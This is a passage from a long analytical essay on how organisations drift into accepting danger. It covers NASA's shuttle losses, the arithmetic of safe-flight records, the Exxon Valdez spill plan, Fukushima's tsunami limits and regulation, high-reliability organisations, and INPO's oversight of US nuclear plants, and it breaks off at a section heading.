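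The language of the reviews shifted over the following years. After another large piece of foam came off the ramp in 1992, one NASA office recorded the loss as an "accepted flight risk", while another recorded it as "not considered a flight or safety issue". These labels contradict each other, because accepting a risk means admitting that it exists. That same year, for the first time, NASA launched a shuttle before closing the investigation of foam loss on the previous flight. By 1993 reviewers were calling foam damage "in-family", meaning within past experience.

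In October 2002 a piece of the ramp tore the insulation on one of *Atlantis*'s boosters. NASA's photographic analysts recommended that managers classify this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to resolve it, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier ramp loss they knew of this way. This time they only asked for a study, and its deadline slipped until after the next two launches, the second of which was *Columbia*'s.

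The space station schedule is probably part of the reason. The station had run billions of dollars over budget, and the White House had in effect put NASA on probation. To regain trust, NASA had to launch a section called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, which meant ten flights in less than sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed the workforce, who said there was undue pressure, over the senior officials who denied it.

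*Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later a piece of foam from its external fuel tank hit its left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day. NASA's engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers wanted to know who had made the requests. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, but this time they didn't have the pictures that might have proved it. They estimated the damage with a model designed for objects about 400 times smaller than the piece of foam. The mission's management team was supposed to meet every day but met five times in sixteen days.

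NASA later worked out that if managers had recognised the damage within the first week, they might have had *Atlantis* ready for a rescue by 10 February. *Columbia*'s crew could have made their supplies last until 15 February. The rescue would have needed everything to go right, but the board considered it conceivable.

The board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to grant exceptions to technical standards. The board also told the White House and Congress to take responsibility for the effect of their decisions.

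NASA found it harder to change its culture than its organisation chart. Vaughan, who worked on the board's staff, recounts that NASA invited bids for a three-year culture programme on 16 December 2003 and wanted them by 6 January. The programme was meant to address NASA's fixation on deadlines, but bidders had only three weeks, over Christmas, to respond. After she explained the organisational causes to a group of administrators, two of them asked why NASA could not simply replace the engineers who had backed down.

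### What a run of safe flights can prove

Before both accidents, people at NASA took safe flights as evidence that a fault was harmless. The sum that gave the odds of fifty quiet years after Aberfan also works backwards, from a safe record to the size of the risk. Let p be each flight's chance of disaster. The chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open, set that chance at 5 per cent:

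(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last flight. If the risk of losing the crew had been 11.7 per cent per flight, or about one in nine, there would still have been a one-in-twenty chance of that record. For the 87 flights between the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia*, the risk that gives the same chance is 3.4 per cent, or about one in thirty.

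In his appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he observed, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The flight record could not have settled the argument, because the chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent at the engineers' rate and almost 100 per cent at the managers' rate. Anyone choosing between the two estimates had to study the hardware.

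In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that if the shuttle were 98 per cent reliable, NASA would have an even chance of losing one within 34 flights. At that reliability, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would still have been about 17 per cent, so the long run without a loss did not refute the estimate. Over the first 113 flights, the actual loss rate was 1.8 per cent.

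The shuttle's flight record gives some support to the reformers of 1986. NASA lost a shuttle on its 25th flight, a rate of 4 per cent. If that had been the true rate and nothing had changed, the chance of the next 87 flights all succeeding would have been about 3 per cent. One accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, so *Challenger* may have been bad luck. But the reforms may well have prevented other losses, and Vaughan warns that people overlook such successes once a second accident has happened. After *Columbia*, the shuttle flew 22 more missions, until 2011, without another loss. By the same calculation, that is too few flights to rule out a failure rate of almost 13 per cent.

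The choice of n matters too. At the readiness review in October 2002, the tank's project manager argued that foam had not seriously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights, three of which had lost foam from the ramp. Most of those flights lost no large piece from the ramp, so they are little evidence of what happens when one comes off. The relevant n was three, for which the 95 per cent limit is 63 per cent. Investigators later counted six such losses before *Columbia*'s, which lowers the limit only to 39 per cent.

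NASA's safety office told the same meeting that there was a 99 per cent probability that the ramp would not shed foam again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office had started counting after three of the known foam losses, had included a second ramp that had never shed foam, and had treated flights without usable photographs as flights without a loss. The board counted seven losses in 72 photographed flights, about ten times the rate implied by the office's figure.

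### Pressure towards an edge that nobody can see

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought something similar happens in most industries under competition. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if the point crosses the first, the staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and the work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third.

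Managers push the point away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Neither group intends to make the work less safe, but together they move the point towards the third boundary. Managers see costs every month and staff feel their workload every day, but the location of the safety boundary may be unknown until an accident reveals it.

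Backup systems can make the boundary even harder to see. If a plant has three independent defences against a fire, a crew that neglects one will usually notice no difference, because the other two still work. Another crew may neglect a second defence for equally good local reasons. Each crew's decision is safe only while the others maintain their defences, and the crews may never meet.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could solve this. A campaign moves the point back, but the pressure from costs and workload continues after it ends. He preferred to make the boundary visible and to train people to recognise it and recover when they get close. The shuttle's history in the 1990s fits his model well. NASA had promised to put safety first, but its budget shrank while it kept nearly all of its programmes.

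Vaughan explains how engineers came to believe that the shuttle was safe, and Rasmussen explains why the errors tended to go in one direction. But Rasmussen's model is a diagram without units. An analyst can draw the boundary after an accident, but the model gives no method for finding it beforehand. An organisation that goes thirty years without an accident may have stayed well away from the boundary or may have been lucky. The model is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for predicting which organisation will fail.

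### Near misses in the laboratory

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this view in an experiment, reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They described the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project to business students, NASA staff and space contractors. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the one whose mission succeeded, and better than the one whose mission failed.

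In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather. Those who learned that a rover had come through similar conditions unharmed were more likely to drive on than those who weren't told this, even though both groups had the same odds of damage. The near miss seems to have made the danger feel smaller without changing what people knew about its probability.

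Participants in the rover experiment already knew the odds, so the earlier escape gave them no reason to worry less. Outside the laboratory, surviving a danger often is a reason to worry less, since a driver who has crossed an old bridge a thousand times has some evidence that it will hold. The experiments also assigned people to conditions at random, which avoids the usual problem of studying only organisations that later had a disaster. But participants made only a few decisions in a short session, with no colleagues, schedule or real spacecraft. The results make Vaughan's mechanism more plausible, but they cannot show that it operates for twenty years in a large agency.

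### Hindsight and chosen cases

An investigator who knows that foam destroyed *Columbia* can search two decades of files for every document about foam. The people who wrote those documents were also dealing with anomalies in many other parts on every mission. Hindsight may therefore make an ordinary record look like a series of warnings. Vaughan largely accepts this, because her account depends on the signals having looked ambiguous at the time.

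Part of Vaughan's case does not rely on hindsight, because it rests on documents written before the accidents. NASA wrote the rule against debris before the first shuttle flight, and the O-ring engineers wrote a series of memos raising concerns before *Challenger*. The evidence on foam is thinner. Vaughan found no similar series of memos before *Columbia*'s last mission, although the foam damage had at times got worse.

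A 1990 study suggests that foam might have looked like a minor risk to a careful analyst. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that failing tiles would destroy an orbiter on about one mission in 1,000, and they attributed about 40 per cent of that risk to debris. Debris damage to tiles would therefore cause about one loss in 2,500 missions, when other experts put the total risk at between 1 and 3 in 100. A manager with a limited budget could have read the study and sensibly spent the money elsewhere. The study covered only tiles, while the foam that doomed *Columbia* hit the panels on the leading edge of the wing.

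It is fair to criticise managers for declining to find out whether the foam could kill a crew, though not to say that anyone should have known it would. The recommendation to classify the October 2002 foam loss as an anomaly and the requests for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing all came before anyone knew the outcome.

Drift differs from legitimate learning in the evidence behind it. Engineers often set cautious limits on a new machine and reasonably relax them as they learn more. A test in which foam hit a wing panel and the panel held would have given NASA a reason to relax its rule on foam. Instead, NASA relaxed the rule because the shuttles kept coming back. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the agency had never done the engineering analysis to support its assessments of foam.

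The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Vaughan's main cases all ended badly, which is why investigators studied them. Perrow's complaint about accident research applies to her as much as to Turner. Suppose that 60 of 100 organisations tolerate some breach of their own standards, and that three of those 60 have a disaster, as does one of the other 40. Investigators who studied the four disasters would find normalised deviance in three of them and might conclude that it was the main cause. Yet 57 of the 60 tolerant organisations had no disaster, and tolerance only doubled the risk, from 2.5 to 5 per cent.

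Nobody knows how often organisations gradually come to accept danger. Vaughan suspects it happens more than people imagine, but she admits that researchers know less about organisations that started to slide and then stopped. Those cases would be the most useful to study. If many organisations stop in time, it would be worth knowing how, and if hardly any do, her account is more alarming than two shuttle accidents can show.

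*Columbia* is also weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it first appears. It happened in the same agency with the same kind of vehicle, and the investigators already had her book on *Challenger*. She drafted their chapter comparing the two accidents, so the similarities they found were not an independent test of her theory. The foam records are better evidence, because NASA staff wrote them flight by flight, before the *Columbia* accident.

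## The view that paperwork narrows what counts as the hazard

Every analyst has to leave something out. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's 1990 study of the shuttle's tiles was useful, but it gave managers no figure for the wing panel that failed on *Columbia*.

Some scholars think that institutions narrow the definition of most hazards once they start to manage them. Officials cannot inspect a hazard, budget for it or train people to handle it until they have decided which events count. They write those events into rules and forms, and staff then collect very little information about anything else. After some years without reports of an unlisted event, people may conclude that it does not happen. An institution can therefore stay attentive and keep up its standards but still miss the danger, as when ferry crews patrol on time with a checklist that omits electric cars.

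### Plans without experience behind them

The sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that promise control over a disaster nobody knows how to control. He developed the idea in *Mission Improbable* (1999), but it began with the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Clarke recalled in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that he went to Alaska to study the response and found in the Valdez public library that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

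Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* examines the contingency plan of Alyeska, the consortium of seven oil companies that owned the Alaska pipeline. The plan ran to 248 pages, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and lists of equipment. State regulators had insisted on a scenario for a very large spill, so Alyeska included two pages on a loss of 200,000 barrels and noted that such a spill was highly unlikely. The *Exxon Valdez* lost about 260,000 barrels, so the planners had the size roughly right.

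Alyeska got almost everything else wrong. It assumed waves under two feet and a five-knot wind, lighter than the wind in its scenario for a small spill. It also assumed flawless communication and immediate agreement among all the agencies. On those assumptions, it expected to recover 65 per cent of the oil, most of it at sea.

The barge that should have carried the boom, a floating barrier, was not loaded, and reloading it delayed its arrival by ten hours. Crews did not get boom around the ship until about 35 hours after it ran aground. They had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, and needed nearly 500,000. The sea was calm for the first two days, much as Alyeska had assumed, but on the third day winds of 70 miles an hour stopped the work.

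The planners based their assumptions about a huge spill in open water on small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed. After the 2010 BP spill, Clarke wrote that no response on open water had ever recovered even 20 per cent of the oil.

Clarke thinks greed is an inadequate explanation for a plan like this. Realistic planning costs money, but people with nothing to gain from a cheap plan accepted it too. Alaska's environmental regulator approved the plan, and the Coast Guard cut back its monitoring of ships. By 1989 the pipeline had operated for twelve years without a catastrophic spill, and when a Coast Guard vice-admiral heard about the grounding, he said, "That's impossible". Clarke suggests that everyone involved had learned to give weight to the pipeline's record and filter out bad news.

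*Mission Improbable* extends the argument to a dozen or so cases, among them the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. Electric utilities planned for reactor accidents by adapting what had worked for storms. Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book favourably, noticed that Clarke wavers on what effect the plans have, the question that matters most for safety. Clarke writes in some passages that they don't affect what organisations do, and in others that they make people less vigilant.

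The Alaskan evidence does not settle whether paperwork narrows what counts as the hazard. In the early 1980s, Alyeska gave other duties to a team that had worked only on preparing for and responding to spills. Its spill plan may have encouraged that decision, but so may several quiet years. It is also easier to call a plan a fantasy after it has failed. Still, anyone who read the plan before 1989 could have asked how much dispersant was in the warehouse, or what would happen if the wind rose.

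A more modest plan might have worked. Alyeska had promised to put boom across Sawmill Bay, the site of an important salmon hatchery, within six hours of a much smaller spill. For several days after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, no major organisation protected the bay. Local fishers pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out.

### Proof of good process

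Alyeska's plan reassured outsiders, but Michael Power, a professor of accounting, is more concerned with records that protect the people who write them. In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguishes the primary risk, which is the harm itself, from the secondary risk of somebody being blamed for it. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation when this comes out.

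Power argues that organisations have put more and more of their effort into managing the secondary risk. After a crisis, officials tend to turn a difficult danger into a problem of organisational control. In Britain, for example, the murders by the doctor Harold Shipman led to new systems for registering and monitoring doctors. Such systems require documents that an auditor can check. As the requirements become more detailed, staff worry more about being seen to break them and spend time on records that they could have spent on the danger.

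This can happen without bad faith. Power thinks that each regulation is usually reasonable and that professionals are rational to avoid blame. But university teachers who fear complaints write blander references, and employers who can learn nothing from them hire consultants to make their own enquiries. Nobody can fix this alone, because a teacher who writes frankly takes on a risk that the others have avoided.

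Power supports his claim with examples rather than measurements, and he calls the review of accountancy magazines that prompted the lecture "impressionistic". He also concedes that the growth of risk management may partly reflect more attention to real dangers. Self-protection is often hard to separate from protecting the public, since a signed inspection log can do both. His argument is most useful for explaining why a person who sees a danger outside the rules may have little reason to raise it, since ignoring it breaks no rule and writing it down creates a record that someone knew.

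### How Japan set the limits at Fukushima

The design basis of a nuclear plant is the set of events that rules require it to withstand. Engineers choose an earthquake, a flood or a broken pipe of a certain size and design the plant to survive it. This gives builders a target and inspectors something to check. But Suzuki (2026) explains in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* that people may not prepare for anything beyond the list. Suzuki wrote this to introduce a review for the Fukushima accident's tenth anniversary in 2021.

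When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s, its engineers allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on a wave from Chile that had reached Japan in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, but TEPCO had assumed in its calculation that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima itself.

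Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, told engineers in its 1990 design guide that they need not consider a long loss of alternating current, because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the emergency generators. This assumption is sensible for ordinary breakdowns, which rarely disable everything at once.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake brought down the power lines, and a tsunami then flooded the switchboards and emergency generators. Two limits that different bodies had set for different hazards proved inadequate within an hour of each other. The reactors lost cooling, and three of them melted down. Suzuki reports that nobody died from direct exposure to radiation, but 160,000 people were displaced at the peak of the evacuation. By March 2020 officials had attributed 2,301 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the indirect effects of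 the earthquake and the evacuation.

### The estimate of 15.7 metres

TEPCO's own tsunami specialists had concluded years earlier that the limit was too low. In *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of the same anniversary review, Okuyama (2026) reconstructs what happened from court testimony and prosecutors' files.

In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion warned that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2006 the government revised its guide to earthquake safety, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told utilities to check their existing plants against it. The check had to cover any tsunami they could reasonably expect during the plant's life, even at very low probability. TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 to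 adopt the Headquarters' view. In the spring of 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that such an earthquake could cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres.

The engineers began to study a breakwater and a sea wall. Their managers found the figure hard to believe. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the department's second most senior manager, later told prosecutors that he had felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with it and thought defences against such a wave would be unrealistic. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers for more research and to keep the old design figure until the results came in.

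Makoto Takao, who led the engineers' group, testified that he "lost heart" at that meeting. A colleague, Toshimichi Kaneto, was sure that the research would confirm the danger and assumed that TEPCO would build defences a little later. In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan countermeasures, but the company rejected that too.

Muto's decision was less absurd than it looks now. The Headquarters had put the chance of such an earthquake on any one part of the trench at about 6 per cent in thirty years and had given its own estimate a low confidence grade. If q is the chance in a single year, then

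1 − (1 − q)^30 = 0.06, so q ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500, and not every such earthquake would send the highest wave to the plant. Many people would accept that risk for a house. For a reactor it is high, since regulators commonly want serious damage to the core to be less likely than one in 10,000 a year. Japan's criminal courts acquitted Muto, in a case that ended in 2025, partly because they did not think the Headquarters' evaluation reliable enough to oblige TEPCO to stop the plant. A civil court in Tokyo had judged it reliable in 2022, but an appeal court reversed that ruling.

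The weaker part of the decision was leaving the old figure in force, with no temporary protection, while the research went on. NASA's managers had done much the same in October 2002, when they asked for a study of the foam and kept flying. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or moved a generator uphill without knowing the exact height of the wave. In 2022 a majority of Japan's Supreme Court held that a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the real tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight doors and similar measures could have prevented the accident.

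TEPCO claimed in its June 2012 report that its employees "could not possibly have imagined" such an earthquake and tsunami. That is fair for a magnitude 9 earthquake, but hardly for water well above the level of the site. According to Okuyama, the public began to learn the details of how managers had rejected the engineers' proposals only in 2017, during the criminal trial, so the lessons in the main accident reports were drawn without those details.

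### What the inquiries said about the regulator

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its own inquiry, known as NAIIC, which reported in July 2012 and called the accident "manmade". The inquiry found that TEPCO had captured its regulator, gaining influence over the officials who were supposed to control it. Okuyama quotes the inquiry's description of a "manipulative management culture" at TEPCO, which strongly influenced the regulators but passed responsibility back to them. The regulator, NISA, was poorly placed to resist because it belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

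NAIIC also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power at the plant. It described TEPCO's risk management as distorted because the company treated stricter rules as a threat to its operations and to its position in lawsuits. This is very close to Power's concept of secondary risk.

The inquiries used the term "safety myth" for the belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. Suzuki describes how the government, the industry and the plants' host towns had all come to depend on it. Towns had accepted reactors on the assurance that they were safe, so an official who proposed a serious evacuation drill would have had to explain why a safe plant needed one. Opponents often went to court, but the argument there tended to become about whether a plant complied with the rules, and judges were not nuclear experts. An operator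 could defend itself by showing that it met the official standard.

In its *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations named the earthquake and tsunami as the direct cause, but it too found that poor prevention and preparation helped make the accident so serious.

Fukushima supports only part of the claim that people stop seeing whatever the rules leave out. Takao's group saw the danger clearly and quantified it. But the plant still met its official limit under the old design basis, which gave their managers a respectable reason to put off acting. Money and TEPCO's political influence probably mattered at least as much as the paperwork.

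### Japan's new rules and the restarts

After the accident, the government abolished NISA and in September 2012 replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Suzuki notes that officials who joined it were supposed to have a "one-way ticket", so they would not return to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The authority's July 2013 standards required operators to prepare for severe accidents, including a total loss of power, and to reassess their tsunami risk. The standards also applied to existing reactors, so an operator could no longer rely on the rules in force when it built the plant.

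The authority has enforced some of these standards at a cost to the industry. In 2020 it made the operator shut down two reactors at Sendai, the first to restart under the new rules, because their back-up facilities against terrorist attack were late. In November 2024 it issued its first refusal under the 2013 standards, rejecting a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

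By the tenth anniversary of the Fukushima accident, nine reactors had restarted. The number reached fifteen in January 2026, when TEPCO restarted its first reactor since the accident, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, so the slow pace suggests that the reviews were more than a formality, though lawsuits and local opposition also caused delays.

Other evidence suggests that the review has narrowed. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit on reactors' working lives from the law that the authority enforces to one that the economy ministry administers. Operators can now run reactors for more than sixty years by not counting certain periods of shutdown. One of the authority's five commissioners, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change, saying that no new scientific finding justified it. The authority still has to approve each reactor's plan for managing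 ageing after thirty years and at least every ten years after that, but a ministry with an interest in electricity supply now decides how long a reactor may run.

The authority's reactor reviews have never covered evacuation. Local governments write the plans, and the authority does not have to approve them before a restart. On 1 January 2024 an earthquake on the Noto peninsula cut roads and destroyed houses near the idle Shika plant. In a nuclear emergency, residents would have needed those roads to escape or those houses to shelter in.

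Even a wide review depends on the operator's data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly for two reactors at Hamaoka, and the authority halted its review of them. The standards covered the right hazard, but the data came from a company with a strong interest in the result.

### When a boundary has to move

No agency can prepare for everything. Power accepts that societies have "no option but to organize in the face of risk", and Clarke observes that one reason to have formal organisations is to simplify decisions. A regulator who told TEPCO to protect the plant against any conceivable wave would have given its engineers no definite standard to design to. Biologists in the 1970s could agree on rules for recombinant DNA partly because they concentrated on laboratory safety and left wider questions aside. The 1963 test ban also worked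 with a narrow scope.

Institutions therefore can't act without some narrowing. But Clarke points out that there are many options between planning for the worst imaginable case and assuming that all will be well. Alyeska's planners, for example, could have kept their scenario of a 200,000-barrel spill and added a storm to it.

A boundary is safer if the people who set it record what they left out and why, because later readers can then check whether the reason still holds. The 1990 guide on power loss gave the reason that workers could repair the lines or the generators. Anyone who compared this with the 2008 tsunami estimate could have seen that a wave across the site might make both repairs impossible.

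Requiring people to reopen the question when new evidence arrives also helps. Japan had such a requirement before the accident in NISA's 2006 order, which led TEPCO's engineers to recalculate the tsunami. The process failed at the next step because a manager responsible for keeping the plants running could postpone acting on the result indefinitely. A duty to reopen the design basis needs a deadline, interim protection and a decision-maker who doesn't lose money if the answer is inconvenient. The shutdown at Sendai suggests that a deadline can work when the regulator is willing to stop a reactor.

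Some safeguards depend less on defining the hazard correctly. A sea wall is useful mainly up to its design height, but a spare generator on a hill can help after a flood, a fire or an event nobody listed. American regulators also turned to portable equipment after Fukushima.

Suzuki worries about the "normal pattern" in which people take an inquiry's report seriously at first and then ignore it. Japanese law guards against this by requiring the Cabinet to report to the Diet every year on its response to the parliamentary inquiry, under a provision reprinted in the Cabinet Office's *FY2019 Summary of Countermeasures for the Accident*. This keeps the 2012 recommendations in view, but a ministry could satisfy the requirement each year with a list of completed measures. The law does not oblige anyone to look for what the inquiry missed, and it took a criminal trial to bring out the engineers'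 account of July 2008.

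## The view that routine management is what keeps people safe

Some organisations do dangerous work every day, mostly by following procedures, and very rarely have fatal accidents. Researchers who have studied them think good routines protect people better than alarm does. On this view, a return to routine after a scare can be an achievement, even though routine looks bad when a ministry files the same list of completed measures every year.

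Supporters of routine management argue that nobody can stay frightened for years. The drug firms that became careful after a serious error gradually relaxed. Frightened people also tend to focus on the last accident, as Parliament did when it wrote its 1969 law around working tips. A weekly test of an emergency pump does not depend on fear. Staff do it whether or not newspapers are covering the danger, and a new employee can learn it from an experienced one.

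### Carriers, air traffic control and a reactor

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, went looking for organisations that seemed likely to fail and had not. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they began with the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Managers from all three met for a day aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* and felt they faced much the same problems. The researchers then made intensive case studies. Questionnaires were of little use at first because nobody knew enough to write good questions.

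Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, judged that of everything they studied, flight operations on aircraft carriers at sea ran closest to the limit of what people can do safely. Nobody on board can know every task that a launch requires. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but how flexibly it worked surprised Rochlin and colleagues. A junior sailor who saw a danger could stop flight operations without asking permission.

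Roberts lists the main practices that the group found:

- In an emergency, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. At quiet times the hierarchy decided.
- Senior managers watched operational decisions and stepped in only when they saw one about to go wrong.
- Staff trained continually, so that they could recognise hazards and respond to problems nobody had expected.
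- Urgent information travelled by several routes. A carrier had twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to telephones that ran on the power of the speaker's voice.
- People checked one another's work. On the carriers, a second crew member watched what the first was doing.

Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who studies organisations, later condensed such findings into five habits. Staff treat small failures as symptoms of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to how the work is actually done, prepare to recover from surprises, and leave important decisions to experts.

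Because of the first habit, this view defends only some routines. By Weick and Sutcliffe's standard, NASA's engineers should have taken every eroded O-ring as a sign that they did not understand the joint. People who follow the routines this view defends therefore worry a good deal, but in small daily amounts, as part of the job.

Roberts acknowledges the weaknesses of the research. The group chose organisations that had succeeded, the opposite fault to that of Turner and Vaughan, who chose failures. The research therefore does not show how many unsafe organisations also train hard and have staff check each other's work. NASA, for example, also had several layers of review. The researchers also studied parts of organisations rather than whole ones. Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran one of their three examples of reliability, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno in 2010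 and killed eight people.

Some of the routines they recorded may have had no purpose either. Roberts repeats an apocryphal story about an American gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could explain why until a veteran recognised the drill for holding the horses that had once pulled such guns.

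### Three Mile Island and the utilities' own inspectors

American nuclear power is a better test, because the industry changed its routines after an accident and has decades of results.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Training had taught the operators to fear too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

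President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It concluded that the equipment had been good enough and that the main problems were with people, including their training, their procedures and the attitudes of the companies and the regulator. It also criticised the belief that complying with regulations makes a plant safe.

The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos urging his company to warn its customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

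Before the end of 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for one another and pass on such warnings. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who carried out more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that their motive was partly selfish, since one company's meltdown could ruin them all.

1. A team of INPO staff, with experienced people on loan from other utilities, visits a plant and watches the work, from control-room shifts to repairs and radiation checks.
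2. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO keeps them confidential, which makes it easier to be blunt.
3. INPO gives the plant an overall rating, which in the 1980s ran from 1, the best, to 5. A plant with a poor rating gets its next full inspection early, and a smaller team visits in between to check on progress.
4. The chief executives meet behind closed doors and see how each company's plants have scored. Rees found that embarrassment in front of their equals moved them more than a private report could.

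Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to care about the inspections. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require property insurance for each site, so that a utility could pay to clean up after an accident. The minimum is $1.06 billion. One mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), writes essentially all of the industry's property cover, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). The utilities own NEIL, so they pay for one another's accidents. By 1984 NEIL would insure at least one utility only if INPO sent NEIL every inspection report. Membership of INPO is voluntary, but a utility that left would probably struggle to insure its reactors.

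If all this fails, the NRC can order a plant to shut. INPO cannot.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Rees's main test of the system is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. An executive at the company, Austin, sent the NRC a file that includes a long letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the company's board (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining, and they told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a rating of 5, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". The managers were defensive, so Pate wrote again, sent a team to check on progress and met the two top executives privately. In October 1986 the rating improved to 4.

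On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's own investigators collected a seven-inch pile of interviews, which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had to argue for permission to read. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

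INPO had therefore recognised bad management more than two years before the shutdown but failed to correct it. Nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that his inspectors had caught anyone asleep. The NRC learned about the sleeping from six General Electric engineers whom the company had put on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers first, and went to the NRC when nothing changed.

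INPO had more influence once the plant was losing money. In October 1987 the chief executive asked INPO's inspectors, in effect, why they were still bringing him problems when he had just reorganised. In January 1988 Pate took the matter to the board. He called the staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to send copies of his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Both top executives left within months. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of what was then the largest fine in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

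Pressure from other utilities helped to remove the managers, but it had achieved little in the two years before the NRC closed the plant. Rees accepts that INPO needs a regulator behind it. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports a similar view from the co-chairman of the commission on the 2010 BP oil spill, who was considering a body like INPO for the oil industry but wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

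Pate objected that the company's recovery plan had too many monitors and committees outside the normal chain of command, because staff would conclude that nobody trusted their managers. He also thought that resentment of the six engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. But those engineers were outsiders, and they exposed the problem. After *Columbia*, investigators asked for more independent authority over managers. Extra monitors can weaken managers' sense of responsibility, but Peach Bottom is poor evidence for having fewer monitors.

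### What the record since 1979 can prove

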